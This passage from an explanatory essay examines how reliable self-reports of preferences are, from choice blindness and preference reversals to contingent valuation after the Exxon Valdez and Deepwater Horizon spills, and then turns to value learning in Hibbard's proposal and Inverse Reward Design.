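Later studies have found choice blindness elsewhere, but to varying degrees. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants corrected 61% of 161 altered answers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an Argentine version in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept some of their original opinion. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found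 that false feedback could make Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people often accept an altered answer as their own, but much weaker evidence that this changes how they would vote.

### Reasons as guesses

The idea that people may not know why they do things predates research on choice blindness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that seems plausible, and an observer could often make the same guess.

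Their best-known example comes from a shopping mall, where researchers asked passers-by to evaluate four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. According to the blog post *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason.

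Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people with a snake phobia looked at slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat. Yet when the researchers asked how much they feared snakes, their answers did not reflect the change.

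In another experiment, students wrote essays against their own views, believing that they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what opinions they had held a week earlier, before writing, the students gave their new opinions instead. Students in a control group remembered their earlier views accurately. As in the surveys with altered answers, people lost track of an opinion they had recently expressed.

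Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and seems a likely one. Someone who says they moved house because the rent doubled is probably correct. People don't mention the position of a pair of stockings on a table because it seems an unlikely reason to prefer that pair.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no programme of experiments had continued it. They introduced choice blindness to fill that gap. Their method has the advantage of being able to detect when a particular person misdescribes a choice. The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it can't identify which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in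 another order.

### When explaining changes the choice

Giving reasons can change what people choose as well as produce bad explanations, so a listener can't simply ignore the explanations and pay attention to the choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet painting, a Van Gogh painting, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest answered questions about their studies and career plans.

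All the students then rated the posters. Those who had given reasons liked the paintings less than the control group did, and liked the humorous posters more. Their average rating for the balloon cartoon was 6.17 out of 9, compared with 3.88 in the control group. Then, while the experimenter was out of the room, each student could choose a poster to take home. Twenty of the 21 students in the control group took a painting, but only 14 of the 22 who had given reasons did.

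Another experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later and reached 40 of the students. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied by these measures than the control group, although the two groups had rated their posters equally highly just before choosing them.

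Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that some features are easier to put into words than others. Someone might love a Monet without knowing why, but when asked for reasons, they can easily say that haystacks are boring, and they come to like the painting less. Weeks later they have stopped thinking about those reasons, and their usual taste returns. This is plausible, but the sample was small. Students who had given reasons were also less satisfied on average when they had taken a painting, so the cat posters that some of them chose don't fully explain their lower satisfaction.

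In an earlier study, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to judge strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. That isn't obviously a mistake, since people don't have to share experts' tastes. The poster study is more convincing because it uses the students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

This is awkward for CEV, because some extra thought seems to have made people choose worse by their own standards. The reflection Yudkowsky had in mind is very different from a few minutes of writing, but his proposal still has to specify the *kind* of thinking involved. Wilson and colleagues also report that analysing their reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. This suggests that asking people for their reasons is riskiest when the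 subject is new to them.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In the poster study, the students seem to have had a taste that their reasons temporarily hid. In other cases, there may be no settled preference to hide. The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets. Take this invented pair:

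- **The safe bet** has a 90% chance of winning $10.
- **The long shot** has a 15% chance of winning $60.

A 90% chance of winning $10 and a 15% chance of winning $60 are both worth $9 on average. If someone asks Anna which bet she would rather play, she picks the first, safer one. But if someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot, which reverses her ranking. Many people answer this way.

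This could cost Anna money. Suppose she is willing to buy bets at the same prices. A trader sells her the long shot for $12, lets her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safe bet from her for $8. Anna is $4 poorer and has no bet, although she agreed to every step.

A common explanation is that people look mostly at the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the prize when they name a price, because both are amounts of money. They then do not lower the figure far enough. Anna starts at $60 and comes down to $12, which is still more than the bet's average value.

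If this explanation is right, Anna worked out a price for the long shot only when somebody asked, so it is a constructed preference, and a different question would have produced a different one. (Surveys that ask people to price environmental damage have a related problem, in that the answers may hardly change with the amount of damage.) But the reversal alone does not prove that Anna has no preference between the bets. She might prefer the safe one and be bad at pricing, in which case a listener who knew how much people overprice long shots could correct for it. The reversal does show that her choice and her prices cannot both accurately reflect one fixed ranking.

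### Reasons, preferences and gaps

These experiments support at least three different conclusions, although people often read them as showing that nobody knows what they want. Each conclusion has different consequences for someone listening to people explain their choices.

People may lack access to their *reasons*. The stocking study supports this, and so do the explanations that fitted only the wrong photograph. A woman who is wrong about why she likes her Monet still likes it, so her mistake matters little if the listener only needs to know what she wants. It matters more if the listener generalises from her explanation. If she says she likes the painting for its blue, a shopping agent may buy her a lot of blue pictures that she doesn't want.

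People may instead lack access to their *preferences*, so they consistently want one thing but report another. The poster study fits this best, since the students' original taste apparently came back. The snake study also fits, if approaching the boa showed a loss of fear that people didn't report. A better procedure might recover the real preference. For example, an assistant could ask people which poster they like without asking why, then ask again a few weeks later.

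Or people may have *no fixed preference* to report. Anna's bets suggest this, though not conclusively, and so do the Swedish voters whose intentions followed a false score. A better question would not help, because the answer depends on the question asked, so the listener has to decide which answer to count. Yudkowsky's term "muddle" would apply to Anna's contradiction without resolving it.

We can't tell from choice blindness which of the last two conclusions is right, because someone who had a clear preference and lost track of it would accept the wrong photograph, and so would someone who barely had a preference. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg are reluctant to say that an opinion isn't real if its owner fails to notice a reversal. They point out that by that test, half of the Swedish population would have no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. That would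 be uncomfortable, but it could still be true. Since people corrected strong answers more often than weak ones, it is probably better to think of opinions as more or less settled than as real or unreal.

### In defence of self-report

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence was weaker than their conclusions suggested. Most of the papers they reviewed gave no correlation between what people reported and what they did, and Nisbett and Wilson took this omission as a sign that the correlations weren't positive. When they wrote to the researchers, only three could still supply the figures. All three correlations were close to zero, but this was a small sample. Nisbett and Wilson also gave weight to studies that found no significant difference in people's reports, although a small study can easily miss a real difference.

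*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study pick the wrong targets for introspection. It does seem unfair to expect a shopper to detect the effect of position, because she sees one arrangement of stockings once, and the effect shows up only when researchers compare many shoppers. She might correctly report that the right-hand pair felt softer to her, but have no way of knowing that its position made it feel that way.

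The best-known defence of verbal reports comes from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out in the 1980s when such reports are accurate. In their account, people can report what they are currently attending to, so thinking aloud during a task usually gives good evidence of how they are thinking. Reports are less accurate when people have to remember what they thought some time ago or explain why they did something, because they fill in what they have forgotten or did not attend to. Explaining can also change people's thinking, as it apparently did in the poster experiment.

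This defence is compatible with most of the experiments, since the stocking and photograph studies both asked for explanations after the choice. A listener can also apply it by paying attention to what people say while they are choosing. If a traveller comparing flights says "eleven hours in Dallas, no", that remark is better evidence than a general account of her travel preferences the next day. It is still limited to what she noticed, and if the order of the flights on the screen influenced her, she probably won't mention it.

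### Hibbard's case for learning values statistically

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the photograph experiment in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first released in 2014) to argue that people cannot accurately write down their own values, so an AI should not get them from a list of rules. He cites the experiment from a survey of the psychology literature and describes the participants as men, although 70 of the 120 were women, an error that does not affect his argument.

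Hibbard then draws an analogy with translation. Programs that used rules written by expert linguists translated badly because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. He suggests that human values may work the same way.

In his design, one system observes people and learns a model of them without acting on the world. A second system then uses this model to choose actions. To evaluate a possible future, it asks the *model* of each person to rate that future from 0 to 1. The model may give different answers on different runs, so the system takes a weighted average:

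u = Σ(P × w) / ΣP

Here *w* is an answer and *P* is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the model of Fred answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.3 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. Fred's rating is then (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.63. The system averages these ratings over everyone.

Hibbard adds a safeguard against changing people to make them easier to please, as with Fred's drug. The model of Fred as he is now, rather than as he would be on the drug, explores a simulation of the future and rates it.

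The photograph experiment supports only part of this argument. It gives a reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, and a rule is often a generalized explanation. A person who wrongly thinks she chose a face for its dark hair might write down "I prefer dark hair". But the participants wrote no rules, and nobody tested whether a statistical method would have predicted their choices better. The argument relies on the translation analogy for that step, and the analogy is weaker for values. Bilingual people can check a translation, but checking whether a system has learned someone's values means consulting that person's judgments and choices, which are the evidence in doubt.

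Hibbard's system also asks people what they want, but the people are simulated. He points out that a model of a person can judge vast numbers of particular futures, which no real person could do when writing a list. This is an advantage, since the experiments cast more doubt on the reasons people give than on their judgments of particular cases. But an accurate model of a person would reproduce that person's mistakes. If Anna ranks bets differently when she chooses between them than when she prices them, her model should do the same, so asking it for a number may give a different ranking from asking it to choose.

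Hibbard expects that averaging over many people will filter out inconsistencies in individual ratings. Averaging cancels errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that people share. If the system learned from the stocking shoppers, it would rate the right-hand pair best, and observing more shoppers would only make it more confident.

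## Surveys that put a price on an oil spill

An error that most people share does the most harm when someone averages their answers and multiplies by a whole population. Economists do this when they estimate what the public has lost in an oil spill. Fishing crews and hotels can show their losses in their accounts, but many people who will never visit Alaska also want its coast to stay clean, and nothing they buy shows how much they value that. Economists call this *passive-use value*. They usually measure it with *contingent valuation*, a survey that describes a programme and asks what people would pay for it.

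### The vote on the escort ships

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. While preparing to sue, the State of Alaska paid for a national survey that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Interviewers spent about 40 minutes with each of 1,043 people, almost half of it explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. They said that the oil had killed 75,000 to 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that bird numbers would recover within three to five years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years.

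The interviewer then listed reasons other people had given for voting against the plan, to make "no" feel acceptable, and asked whether the person would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The researchers assigned each person one of these amounts at random. They also made choices that would tend to lower the estimate, such as leaving out photographs of oiled birds and counting "not sure" as a no.

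At $10, 67% voted for the plan. Support fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Each person also answered a follow-up question with a higher or lower amount. From all these answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30, or $2.8 billion across the country's English-speaking households.

The median is the highest tax that would win a majority, but calculating the public's total loss requires the mean. The researchers calculated a lower bound for the mean by assuming that each person would pay only the lowest amount consistent with their answers. Someone who accepted $30 and refused $60 counted as $30. The result was $53.60 per household, or $4.87 billion in total. About $22 of the $53.60 came from the roughly 9% of people who would apparently pay more than $250, so the total depends heavily on a small share of high answers.

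Some people also voted with beliefs about the plan that differed from what the interviewer had described. Roughly a third thought the ships would prevent only some of the damage or none of it, and others expected the next spill to be worse than the last. About 18% volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. A "no" from this last group is weak evidence of how much they value a clean coast. Adjusting statistically for all these beliefs raised the median from $30 to $48.

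Exxon spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration, and settled for another $1 billion in damages and restitution. One estimate put the lost recreation in the Sound at only $4 million, so the argument for a large payment to the public relied mostly on passive-use value.

### The NOAA panel's conditions

Exxon had sponsored its own research, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for future spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), the panel concluded that a well-run survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It did not think a court should simply adopt the survey's figure.

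They wanted a random sample, preferably face-to-face interviews, and a vote on a stated price. They advised against asking "What is the most you would pay?", because people rarely put a price on a public good and can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. Interviewers should remind people about undamaged places elsewhere and other uses for their money, offer a way not to answer, and ask why people voted as they did. When unsure about a design choice, researchers should choose the option that gives a lower value.

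The panel put the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It would judge the findings unreliable if the survey suffered from any of these problems:

- Many people refused to take part or to answer the valuation question.
- The answers responded too little to the size of the damage.
- People did not understand the task.
- People did not believe that the environment would fully recover as described.
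- People did not explain their votes by referring to the programme's cost or value.

These are mostly tests of whether the answers are consistent with each other. Arrow and colleagues wanted such tests because nobody can check a passive-use value against a market price. They thought the answers had to be at least internally consistent before anyone could believe that they "corresponded to some reality". The Alaska survey already followed most of their recommendations, but Arrow and colleagues criticised it for not checking thoroughly whether respondents believed what they were told about recovery.

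### Deepwater Horizon

A larger study followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in which a BP well released about 134 million gallons of oil. For *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017), interviewers asked 3,656 American adults to vote on a programme to prevent similar damage, funded by a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

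At a tax of $15, 52% voted to prevent the smaller set of injuries and 58% voted to prevent the larger set. At $435, 24% and 28% did. Support fell as the tax rose, and at every price more people voted to prevent the larger set, as economic theory predicts. The lower-bound mean willingness to pay was $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. The researchers multiplied $153 by about 113 million households to get $17.2 billion.

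This is better evidence about quantity than the Alaska survey gave, because the researchers varied the damage at random. But theory predicts only that people should pay more to prevent more damage, not how much more. Dolphins, corals and young turtles together added $17, and nobody can check whether that is too little. Only 48% of the sample took part, compared with 75% in the Alaska survey, although the researchers also sent a questionnaire to households they had missed.

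The $17.2 billion is also hard to compare with the $2.8 billion from Alaska, because the first comes from a mean and the second from a median. In the Gulf survey, the median for the larger set of injuries was between $15 and $65, so a total based on it would have been at most about $7.3 billion. BP's settlement included $8.8 billion for natural resource damages, but the reasoning behind that figure is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

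### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence against contingent valuation comes from a study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the first group offered 4 cents a bird and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

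People may reasonably value each extra bird less than the one before, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see how a consistent person could pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the next 198,000. Some critics think people are paying for a "warm glow", the pleasant feeling of having supported a good cause. That feeling may be about the same however many birds survive.

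In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Carson, who led the Alaska survey, defends the answers people gave in the mall. They had also read that the birds at risk were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. He thinks many professional ecologists would have treated these losses as about the same. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

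The percentages may well explain why the three groups gave similar answers, but not why the answers were as high as $80. Someone who cares only about the population's survival has little reason to prevent a loss of much less than 1%.

Other contingent valuation surveys have done better on this test. Carson reviewed the literature in 1997 and found 30 split-sample tests in which people responded to quantity. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about DDT off Los Angeles and the other about an Australian conservation zone, people were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger benefit. Carson adds that people can have good reasons for valuing different quantities the same. For example, they may doubt that the government could deliver a very large project, or they may welcome a few more wolves but not many more. This defence makes the test less useful, because if a researcher can explain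 both a large difference and no difference, neither result is much evidence of whether people valued what the survey described.

### Saying and paying

People are also more likely to say they would pay when they do not actually have to. *Consequentiality and Contingent Values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) describes how researchers test for this *hypothetical bias* by comparing survey answers with actual payments for public goods.

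John Duffield and David Patterson asked some people whether they would give money to maintain the flow of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others to give it immediately. More people said they would give than actually gave, but the average gift was about the same in both groups. In Norway, people overstated what they would pay to join an environmental organisation. The problem also affects ordinary purchases. A survey about strawberries overestimated how many people would buy them, sometimes by as much as 50%.

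Carson cites a review of experiments that compared hypothetical payments with actual ones, in which the median ratio of hypothetical to actual was 1.35. He doubts that this ratio applies to a good contingent valuation survey, because the experimenters often tell people repeatedly that their answers will have no effect. He and his colleagues also compared 616 survey estimates with estimates from behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish. The survey estimates were 11% lower on average. But these comparisons involve goods that affect people's behaviour, so they support only indirectly the use of surveys about a coast that the respondents will never see.

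### Whether to abandon the method

The economist Jerry Hausman helped lead the criticism after Exxon Valdez. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he concluded that two decades of research had not solved the method's main problems. People still overstated what they would pay, changed their answers too little when the quantity changed, and demanded far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. He believes that respondents often have no stable preference and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", which would make these answers constructed preferences. Until researchers fix these problems, Hausman would give the surveys "zero weight" in public decisions and rely on the political process and on experts who work out what it would cost to restore the environment.

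In the same journal issue, Carson argues that leaving passive-use value out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. He also sees limits to using restoration as a measure. In his extreme example, a calculation based on habitat could let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. He says that theory predicts a large gap between what people would pay for a public good and what they would accept to give it up, and that a similar gap appears in real trades.

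The two sides also disagree about the *adding-up test*. Suppose one group would pay $50 to clean two lakes and another would pay $40 to clean only the first. A third group, told that they have already paid for the first lake, should then offer about $10 for the second. If they offer $35, the survey fails the test. Diamond and Hausman wrote in an earlier article, also called *Contingent Valuation*, that they knew of no survey that had passed such tests. Carson replies that people also fail them when valuing coffee and pizza. This is a fair defence of the respondents, but it does not show which figure a court should use.

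The argument continues. *From Hopeless to Curious* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) answered Hausman point by point but did not claim that the debate was settled in the method's favour. In February 2024, the economist John Whitehead was still arguing with critics about one adding-up test. Both sides have done paid work for interested parties. Carson has worked on damage assessments for governments, and he notes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that Hausman and others testified for oil and chemical companies.

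Hausman's evidence gives good reason to distrust a precise total. "Zero weight" seems too strong, because the votes respond to price and, in the better surveys, to quantity. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers are better at estimating which of two products people prefer than how much they would pay for either. They suggested that experts should value a few reference spills, so that later surveys could ask whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing one of those.

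### Correcting the answers

Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, divides the remedies into changes to the survey and adjustments to the answers afterwards. One change is a script, often called "cheap talk", that tells people about the bias before they vote. It might say that many people in earlier surveys voted for a programme and then would not pay for it, and ask respondents to answer as if the bill were real. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a long script brought hypothetical votes close to real ones. John List later found that a script worked on ordinary collectors in sports card auctions but not on experienced dealers. Because everyone gets the same warning, a script may also lead people who were already answering accurately to understate what they would pay.

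A *certainty question* comes after the vote. The interviewer asks people who said yes how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts the less certain votes as no. Loomis reports that this can bring survey values down to what people actually contribute. But the researcher has to compare the answers with real payments to find out whether a 7 is certain enough.

Other researchers try to make the vote *consequential*, meaning that people believe it could affect both the decision and what they pay. Before the Gulf interviews, for example, each household received a letter on official Department of Commerce paper that stressed the study's importance for policy. Carson and Groves treat some survey answers as economic choices, much like votes in a referendum. They argue that nobody gains by voting against their real preference when people can vote only yes or no, everyone must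 pay if the programme goes ahead, and the vote does not affect later offers. This is a convincing argument that people have a reason to be honest, but someone whose vote is one among thousands still has little reason to think hard about whether they could afford the tax.

The most direct correction is to scale down survey answers using experiments that compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. If people in similar experiments state 1.35 times what they pay, a survey value of $30 becomes about $22. But 1.35 is the median ratio across experiments that differ widely. Arrow and colleagues expected surveys to overstate willingness to pay but thought no "automatic or mechanical calibration" was possible.

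### Pooling stated and real choices

Economists can combine survey answers with people's real choices, where some exist. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way of doing this to forecast how travellers would respond to new services, which only the survey could cover because nobody had used them yet.

Their approach assumes that people make the same trade-offs in both settings, but that chance affects their answers more in one than in the other. In a simple version, a household's net benefit from a programme is V = a − b × price, where *a* is how much it wants the programme and *b* is how much it minds paying. It says yes if V plus some random noise is above zero. With the usual assumption about the noise, this gives a *logit* model:

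Real choices: P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

Stated choices: P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μV))

The number μ is the *scale factor*. If the noise in survey answers is spread twice as widely as in real choices, μ is 0.5. The researcher finds the values of *a*, *b* and μ that make both sets of choices most probable. If *a* and *b* both look half as large in the survey as in the real choices, the researcher using this model attributes the difference to noisier answers rather than different preferences.

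Suppose V = 3 − 0.05 × price. At $60, V is zero and half of the households would pay. The table shows the results of a survey whose answers are twice as noisy, and of one in which people also answer as though the programme were worth $40 more to them than it is.

| Price | Would pay | Say yes (noise only) | Say yes (noise and $40 bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| $60 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
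| $100 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Random noise in the answers flattens the curve of yes votes against price without moving its midpoint. It also produces extra yes votes at high prices, so the 9% in Alaska who would apparently pay over $250 may be too high. The scale factor can correct for this.

The scale factor μ cannot correct the $40 bias. In the last column, the survey model is μ × (5 − 0.05 × price), which is zero at $100 for any value of μ, because μ multiplies both numbers in the brackets and so doesn't change their ratio. Removing the bias requires subtraction, so researchers often give the survey its own constant, which here is 5, compared with 3 for the real choices. They then forecast with the constant from the real choices.

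This works for a new train on a route where people already buy tickets, but not for passive use of Prince William Sound, because there are no real choices from which to estimate the second constant. People would vote the same way in the survey whether they would truly pay $100 or would pay $60 and exaggerate by $40.

### When lying pays

The people answering so far have meant what they said, but some people can gain by giving a false answer. If a charity asks whether you would give to a river fund, saying yes may persuade it to start a campaign, and you can then leave the giving to others. For this reason, Carson expects surveys about voluntary gifts to overstate what people will pay. Shoppers have a similar reason to say they would buy a new product, since they can decide later whether to buy it. Once the product is on sale, they may do better to seem reluctant and hope the price falls.

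In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that people would understate their interest in public goods so that others would bear the cost. So whether people exaggerate or hold back depends on how they think their answer will be used. The vote on the escort ships removes most of the incentive to do either, because the tax would apply to everyone if the plan went ahead. The follow-up question partly restores that incentive, because someone who has just accepted $30 and is then asked about $60 may suspect that the government would waste the extra money, and refuse a price they would otherwise have paid.

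Drazen Prelec, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), proposed paying people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. They score well if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. For someone who gives answer *k*, the score is:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer, and yⱼ is this person's own prediction. The first part rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the positive number α sets how much it counts.

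Suppose that 40% of people say they would pay a $60 tax and 60% say they would not. Those who said yes had predicted 50% yes, and those who said no had predicted 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or about 0.29. With α = 1, someone who said yes scores:

ln(0.40 / 0.29) + 0.40 × ln(0.50 / 0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.50 / 0.60) ≈ 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31

The same calculation gives −0.20 for someone who said no. Answering honestly still made sense for that person, who did not know the result and expected only 20% to say yes. Suppose 20% had said yes, with those who said yes still predicting 50% and those who said no still predicting 20%. Fewer people would then have predicted 50%, so the geometric means would have been about 0.24 for "yes" and 0.73 for "no". The first part of the score would have been ln(0.80 / 0.73), or 0.09, for "no" and ln(0.20 / 0.24), or −0.18,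 for "yes".

The reason is that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who wants the escort ships will usually expect more support for them than someone who doesn't. People should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate support for their own answer, so they should expect that answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning each person does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, and in which people who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about what others think. It also assumes that people care only about the score, but a fisherman in Valdez who would gain thousands of dollars from the escort ships might give up a small bonus to vote for them.

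The score also doesn't help someone who doesn't know the answer. A woman might sincerely believe that she would pay $60, but refuse when the bill came. "Yes" is her honest answer, so the scheme encourages her to give it. Her score depends on what other people say and predict, not on what she would actually pay. If thousands of others make the same mistake, "yes" may become surprisingly common and earn them all a bonus. Someone who had no view until the interviewer asked can be just as honest about the view they formed on the spot. In the Montana experiment, the researchers could at least discover the overstatement by collecting money for the rivers.

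## Treating a stated goal as evidence

When nobody can check a statement against a payment, a listener can still consider the circumstances in which the speaker made it. An engineer who writes a goal for a robot is thinking about the places where she expects it to work, so her wording may be reliable there and misleading elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method based on this idea, in which the robot treats its written goal as evidence about the goal the engineer intended. The approach described here comes from that paper and several that followed it up to 2022. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to scale it up or test it with language models.

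### A goal written without lava in mind

In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a *reward function*, which adds points for reaching the gold and subtracts points for crossing grass, and it works wherever she tests it. But she doesn't anticipate lava, so the function subtracts no points for it, and a robot that takes the function literally will drive straight into it.

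The robot can avoid this if it has a reasonable human model of Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a goal if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the setting she has in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal, training setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the stated goal produces there)

In symbols, this likelihood is:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

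- w̃ is the goal Alice wrote, and w* is her true goal. Each is a list of weights, such as −3 for a step on grass.
- M̃ is the training setting, meaning the terrain she had in mind.
- ξ is a path the robot might take through M̃ while pursuing w̃, and φ(ξ) counts what is on the path, such as steps on grass.
- w* · φ(ξ) multiplies each count by its true weight and adds the results, which gives the path's value by Alice's real standards. E averages this over the paths the robot might take.
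- β is how good Alice is at writing goals. At β = 0 she writes them at random, and at a high β she almost always writes one of the best goals for M̃.
- exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the robot divides by the total of the same expression over every goal Alice could have written.

Here is an invented case. Reaching the gold is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. In Alice's test field, the short route takes five steps, three of them on grass, and the long route takes eight steps on dirt. Alice can write "avoid grass", which sends the robot the long way, or "ignore grass", which sends it the short way. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods are:

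| Alice's true goal | Value of long route | Value of short route | Chance she writes "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grass step costs 3 extra | 2 | −4 | 95% |
| Grass makes no difference | 2 | 5 | 18% |

The 95% is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻²), since multiplying the two values by β gives 1 and −2. If the robot starts with even odds, reading "avoid grass" raises its belief that Alice minds grass to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.18), or 84%.

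Now suppose that Alice might also mind lava. There is no lava in the field, so minding it wouldn't change the value of either route, and she is just as likely to write "avoid grass" whether she minds it or not. Her instruction is therefore no evidence about lava and shouldn't change the robot's belief about it. A literal robot instead takes her silence to mean that she doesn't mind lava.

The *posterior* is what the robot believes after reading the goal:

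P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

P(w*) is the *prior*, or how plausible each possible true goal was beforehand. The posterior is hard to compute because the robot would have to plan its behaviour for every goal that Alice might have written, so the researchers used approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in the training setting, then reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more reliable Alice is assumed to be at writing good goals, the larger β is.

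### Caution, and what it costs

The robot still has to decide how to act under its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks crossing lava is equally likely to lose or gain 100 points. These average to zero, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross the lava whenever that was shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible goals from the posterior and choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest. If a four-step path across the lava is worth 6 points apart from the lava, its worst case is −94. An eight-step path around it is worth 2 points under every goal in the sample, so the robot goes around.

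This rule needs a reference point. If the designer happened to set the scale so that one action always scored zero, the robot would choose that action unless another was better under every sampled goal. In the researchers' tests, the robot did best when it compared each step with what it would typically have met in training. It also did better when it took the worst case separately at each step than once for a whole path, probably because a small sample rarely includes one goal that is pessimistic about everything.

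They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no instructions about it. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In both versions, the new method entered lava less often than a robot that took its stated goal literally. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and nothing that identified lava. It did worse when the robot first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the robot sometimes classified lava as the target before it began reasoning about goals.

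These results show that the inference can work if designers make the kind of mistake the method assumes, but not that they do make it, because the researchers chose the goals themselves or drew them at random. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true goal. And a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid good ones too, such as a giant pot of gold that nobody mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method to ask them.

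### Five answers from Ana

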